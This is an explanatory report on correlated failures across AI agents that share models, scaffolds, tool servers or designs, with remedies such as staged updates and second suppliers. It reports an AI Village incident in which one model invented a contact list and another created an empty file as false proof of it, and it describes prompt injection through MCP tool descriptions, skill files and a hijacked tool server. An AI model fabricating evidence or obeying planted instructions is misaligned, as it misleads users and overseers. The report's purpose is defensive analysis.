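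Correlation does not change the average number of failures. If 1,000 companies each run an agent that fails on 1% of days, ten of them will have a failure on an average day, whatever the value of *ρ*. The number varies much more from day to day, however. For *n* companies, its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is:

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*])

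This gives about 3 if the failures are independent and about 55 if *ρ* is 0.3. In the extreme case, all the companies use the same agent, so anything that breaks it affects them all.

| Agents used by 1,000 companies | Average failures per day | Days when all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, each failing on 1% of days | 10 | Practically none |
| One common agent that fails on 1% of days | 10 | About four a year |
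| A better common agent that fails on 0.5% of days | 5 | About two a year |

Convergence on the better agent halves the average number of failures but creates a new danger that many systems will fail together. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harm grows with the number of systems that fail at once. When one hospital's booking system stops, nearby hospitals can take some of its patients, but not if every hospital in the region loses its system on the same morning.

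### What agents can share

Two agents can look unrelated to a buyer and still depend on the same thing.

| Shared cause | Which agents it could affect at once | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every agent that calls it | A model that makes different mistakes |
| Scaffold code | Every product that includes the component | A different component for the same job |
| Protocol library | Every client or server built with it | A second implementation of the protocol |
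| Tool server | Every agent connected to it, whoever made the agent | Another source for the same service |
| Design idea | Every agent that works that way, even without common code | A different way of doing the job |

Agents that share a fault fail together only if something triggers it in all of them at about the same time. A supplier's update can do this, and so can an attacker who uses one method against many targets. A fault that depends on an unusual request may appear in one company this week and another next month.

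### Programs written separately

Engineers sometimes write a critical program several times and let the versions vote, a method called N-version programming. With three versions, two correct ones outvote a faulty third. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

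Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the 1,255 inputs. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

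The students had misunderstood the same parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others covered only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a line. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with the others.

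*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode on the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the first 200 tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
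| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected from independent failures | 127 | 115 |

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and the agents' programs about four times as often. This ratio also depends on how often each program fails, so the lower figure for agents doesn't show that they are more varied than students.

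Ron and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each pair of programs, the same quantity as *ρ* in the formula above. It can be measured only if both programs failed at least once, which was true of 158 pairs written by different brands of agent. Of these, 87 had a correlation of exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on identical inputs, and 50 had a correlation of zero or less, meaning that they had no tendency to fail together. Only 21 fell in between, so an average would describe few of the pairs. Identical failures were only modestly more common within a brand, at 65% of measurable pairs, than across brands, at 55%.

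One mistake in geometry caused most of the overlap. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought the common faults they examined came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. The circle mistake looks more like a gap in knowledge. In either case, the mistake comes from the task itself, so changing the scaffold or programming language does little to prevent it.

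Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. But the worst groups failed on 419, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. The experiment covered one small, unusually mathematical program, so these numbers may not carry over to everyday work. The results do show that agents from competing companies can make the same errors without copying one another.

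### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in models without scaffolds. It counted how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
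| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. If that pattern has continued, today's leading models may share a larger proportion of their mistakes than older models did, although they make fewer.

The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would often pick the same one. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the overlap, because two good models would both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of *ρ*. This kind of overlap matters most when agents vote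 or check one another.

Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. If the model that reviews a coding agent's risky actions comes from the same company as the agent's main model, it may miss the mistakes the main model is most likely to make.

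Models from different companies can make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. A customer who bought from both companies for safety would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

### Faults in common components and designs

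*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "model monoculture" as a risk whenever agents share a model, training background or prompt. A company can check for these similarities among its own agents, but not between its agents and the strangers' agents they meet online. The report adds that copies of one agent can repeat a flaw identically, whereas human employees would usually respond in different ways.

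Researchers have already found weaknesses that affect several products at once. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which hidden instructions in tool descriptions misled agents that used live MCP servers. This weakness can remain even after developers completely rewrite the protocol library, because the model still receives the server's description. In other research they cite, harmful instructions in skill documentation got past the defences of four major agent frameworks, and public vulnerability records already include real incidents. Because many products accept the same skills, a malicious skill can move easily between them.

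A shared tool server can connect companies that have never dealt with one another. In a hypothetical case from the Australian report, an attacker takes over a popular server and adds instructions to its normal replies. Some agents obey the instructions, while others include them in summaries they pass to other agents. Within hours, the attack affects dozens of organisations, including some that had checked their own agents carefully.

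Even servers with separate owners may contain the same mistakes. Research by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Several brands of agent made the circle mistake independently, which suggests that if a few coding agents write most of the servers, many servers could share the same mistakes.

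Dai found related faults in deepagents and Pi, even though they use different programming languages. In both, one part of the program passed on a value in a form another part did not recognise. In deepagents, the value was "//secrets", the folder name that got past a rule against deletion. In Pi, the mismatch could make a temporary limit on requests to the model look like a full context window. Pi would then replace the conversation history with a summary and permanently lose the original. Both programs carried on after the mistake when they should have stopped.

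These two faults would not normally occur together, because they have different triggers. But the scaffolds share a programming habit, so someone who found the fault in one would know where to look in the other. Pi also classifies many errors by searching the message for particular words. If other scaffolds do the same, a model supplier that changed the wording of its error messages could make them all misclassify errors at once. Dai presents the cases as illustrations from a small, hand-picked sample, so they can't show how common such faults are.

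### Windows and CrowdStrike

Security experts had a similar argument about Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that nearly all personal computers had the same vulnerabilities, citing estimates that Windows had 94% to 97% of the market. Self-spreading programs such as Slammer could move quickly because the next computer was likely to have the same vulnerabilities as the last.

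The report distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects against a random breakdown, but if it has the same flaw as the first, it does not protect against an attack that can reach both. The report's publisher, an industry association that had supported antitrust action against Microsoft, had an interest in the conclusion. The reasoning about spare computers still holds, and it also applies to a company that runs ten copies of one agent.

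On 19 July 2024, a much less common product caused a failure of this kind. CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for attacks and receives frequent updates over the internet. That day, it sent out a file of new detection rules that made millions of Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new rule needed 21 pieces of information but the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory beyond the end of the list.

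Earlier tests had missed the fault because their rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to read it. A separate program checked new rules before release, but it was also written on the assumption that all 21 items would be there, and it failed for the same reason as the software.

Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, yet it disrupted hospitals and airlines. Overall market share can therefore be a poor guide to the damage a component could do. An agent component in 1% of products might do more damage than one in 30% if banks or hospitals all chose the less common one. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* says Linux and Apple computers were unaffected because they did not use the faulty file. An organisation that ran essential services on more than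 one operating system could have kept some of them going.

### When a common design is safer

A widely used component has more people looking for its faults and more customers demanding repairs. When its developers fix a fault, every product that installs the update benefits. Separate copies, such as DARS-Agent's copy of SWE-agent, lose this advantage. CrowdStrike's customers recovered fairly quickly, with about 99% of the Windows installations back online ten days after the crash. But popularity does not guarantee careful inspection, and it makes a component more attractive to attackers.

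Several weak designs can be worse than one good one. Suppose two agents each approve a harmful action 3% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. If both must approve, harmful actions get through 0.96% of the time. A single agent that made this mistake 0.5% of the time would be safer and cheaper. In the coding experiment, none of the 11 Codex programs in the main test failed on any input, while the average group of three failed on 131. A buyer who knew this in advance should have chosen Codex without a vote, but voting offered other buyers some protection against a bad choice.

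Diversity can also give an attacker more ways in. If five different agents can all open the same customer database, and each has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there is about a 5% chance that at least one has one. With five copies of a single agent, the chance is 1%. Diversity helps when one working agent is enough to prevent the harm or keep a service running, but it hurts when one faulty agent is enough to cause the harm.

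A shared tool can reduce the quality of decisions even without a fault or an attack. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same group. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

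If two firms rank candidates with the same algorithm, the firm that hires second often has to settle for the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it might have found a strong candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though the two hires would be better on average if neither firm used it. Neither firm can expect a better hire if it alone goes back to its own ranking. An almost perfect shared algorithm, however, would give both firms better hires.

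Kim and colleagues used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement among models is reasonable, because a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere, but the rest could shut capable people out of a whole market.

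*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring. It calculates a limit on the total loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Overall welfare can stay high even if particular applicants lose every opportunity, so this does not settle the concern about exclusion. Both hiring models apply best to agents that compete for something scarce, such as appointments or discounted tickets, and much less to errors such as deleting the wrong file.

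### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it does best | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged updates | Stops a faulty release before it reaches everyone | Repairs arrive later | Flaws already present in every copy |
| A second supplier | Keeps work going when the first supplier fails | A second system to pay for, test and maintain | Components and mistakes that both suppliers share |
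| Diversity at one layer | Separates a critical check from the part it checks | More combinations to test | Faults in the layers that stay the same |
| Stopping when agents disagree | Prevents an action that only one agent got wrong | Delays and unnecessary refusals | Mistakes that both agents make |
| Limits on the rate of actions | Reduces the damage before someone responds | Interruptions to legitimate work | A single, very harmful action |

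After the crash, CrowdStrike began sending detection rules to a small group of computers first and widening the release only if no problems appeared. It also gave customers more control over when and where they received updates, and hired two outside companies to review its code. If a product has a million users and the first stage covers 1% of them, a fault that is immediately obvious reaches only 10,000 people.

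Fast release schedules make staged releases harder for agents. At 18 releases a week, the fastest rate Ben Sghaier and colleagues recorded, a process with four one-day stages would have about ten releases in progress at any time. Engineers might struggle to tell which one had caused a problem. A developer could release less often or use shorter stages for minor changes. Urgent security fixes are the hardest case, because a staged release leaves most users exposed for longer.

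Second suppliers used to be very expensive. Shape of Code puts the cost of *N* independent versions of a program at about *N* times the cost of one, and notes that language models have greatly reduced this cost. For a company that buys agents, much of the remaining cost comes from testing the second agent, setting up its permissions and training staff to use it. A common protocol such as MCP helps because both agents can use the same tools. The company should also compare the two agents' mistakes on its own tasks, since different brands may rely on the same model. A backup can also fail if thousands of companies choose the same one and overload it when their main supplier goes down.

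Diversifying one layer of an agent costs less than replacing the whole agent. A company could keep its usual agent and have another supplier's model review payments and deletions. Reid and colleagues recommend varying models particularly when one judges another's work. They also suggest having agents answer before they see one another's answers, which costs almost nothing and makes it harder for a confidently stated mistake to spread.

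An account of the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, shows the limits of mixing models. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, a Claude model created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The models were different, but they all relied on one shared folder. A label showing who had created the file, and from what evidence, would have addressed the problem more directly than adding another model.

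Variation can also come from inside a single design. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) describes Microsoft's plan to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms. This takes little extra work because the developer still maintains one product. Scrambling makes attacks that depend on how the code is arranged harder to reuse, but it would not correct a mistake in what the program is supposed to do.

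Two agents can be useful together even if neither is reliable enough to decide alone. Knight and Leveson describe two existing uses of paired programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs calculated the positions of the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed by too much for too long. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red. An agent could follow the same rule and delete a file only if a second agent approved. If each agent refused 2% of safe deletions, the pair would refuse up to 4%. That rate is acceptable for protecting a customer database, but probably too high for clearing temporary files. The rule also works only if the agent can stop safely, which may not be possible halfway through moving money between accounts.

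Limits on how fast agents can act can contain the damage from a failure even if nobody foresaw its cause. If 1,000 companies each run one agent that may delete at most 20 files an hour, a fault that appears in all of them at once can destroy at most 20,000 files in the first hour. Reid and colleagues warn that the right limit is hard to choose. They also found that no organisation can stop a failure spreading across many companies' systems, and that it is unclear who would be legally protected if they tried.
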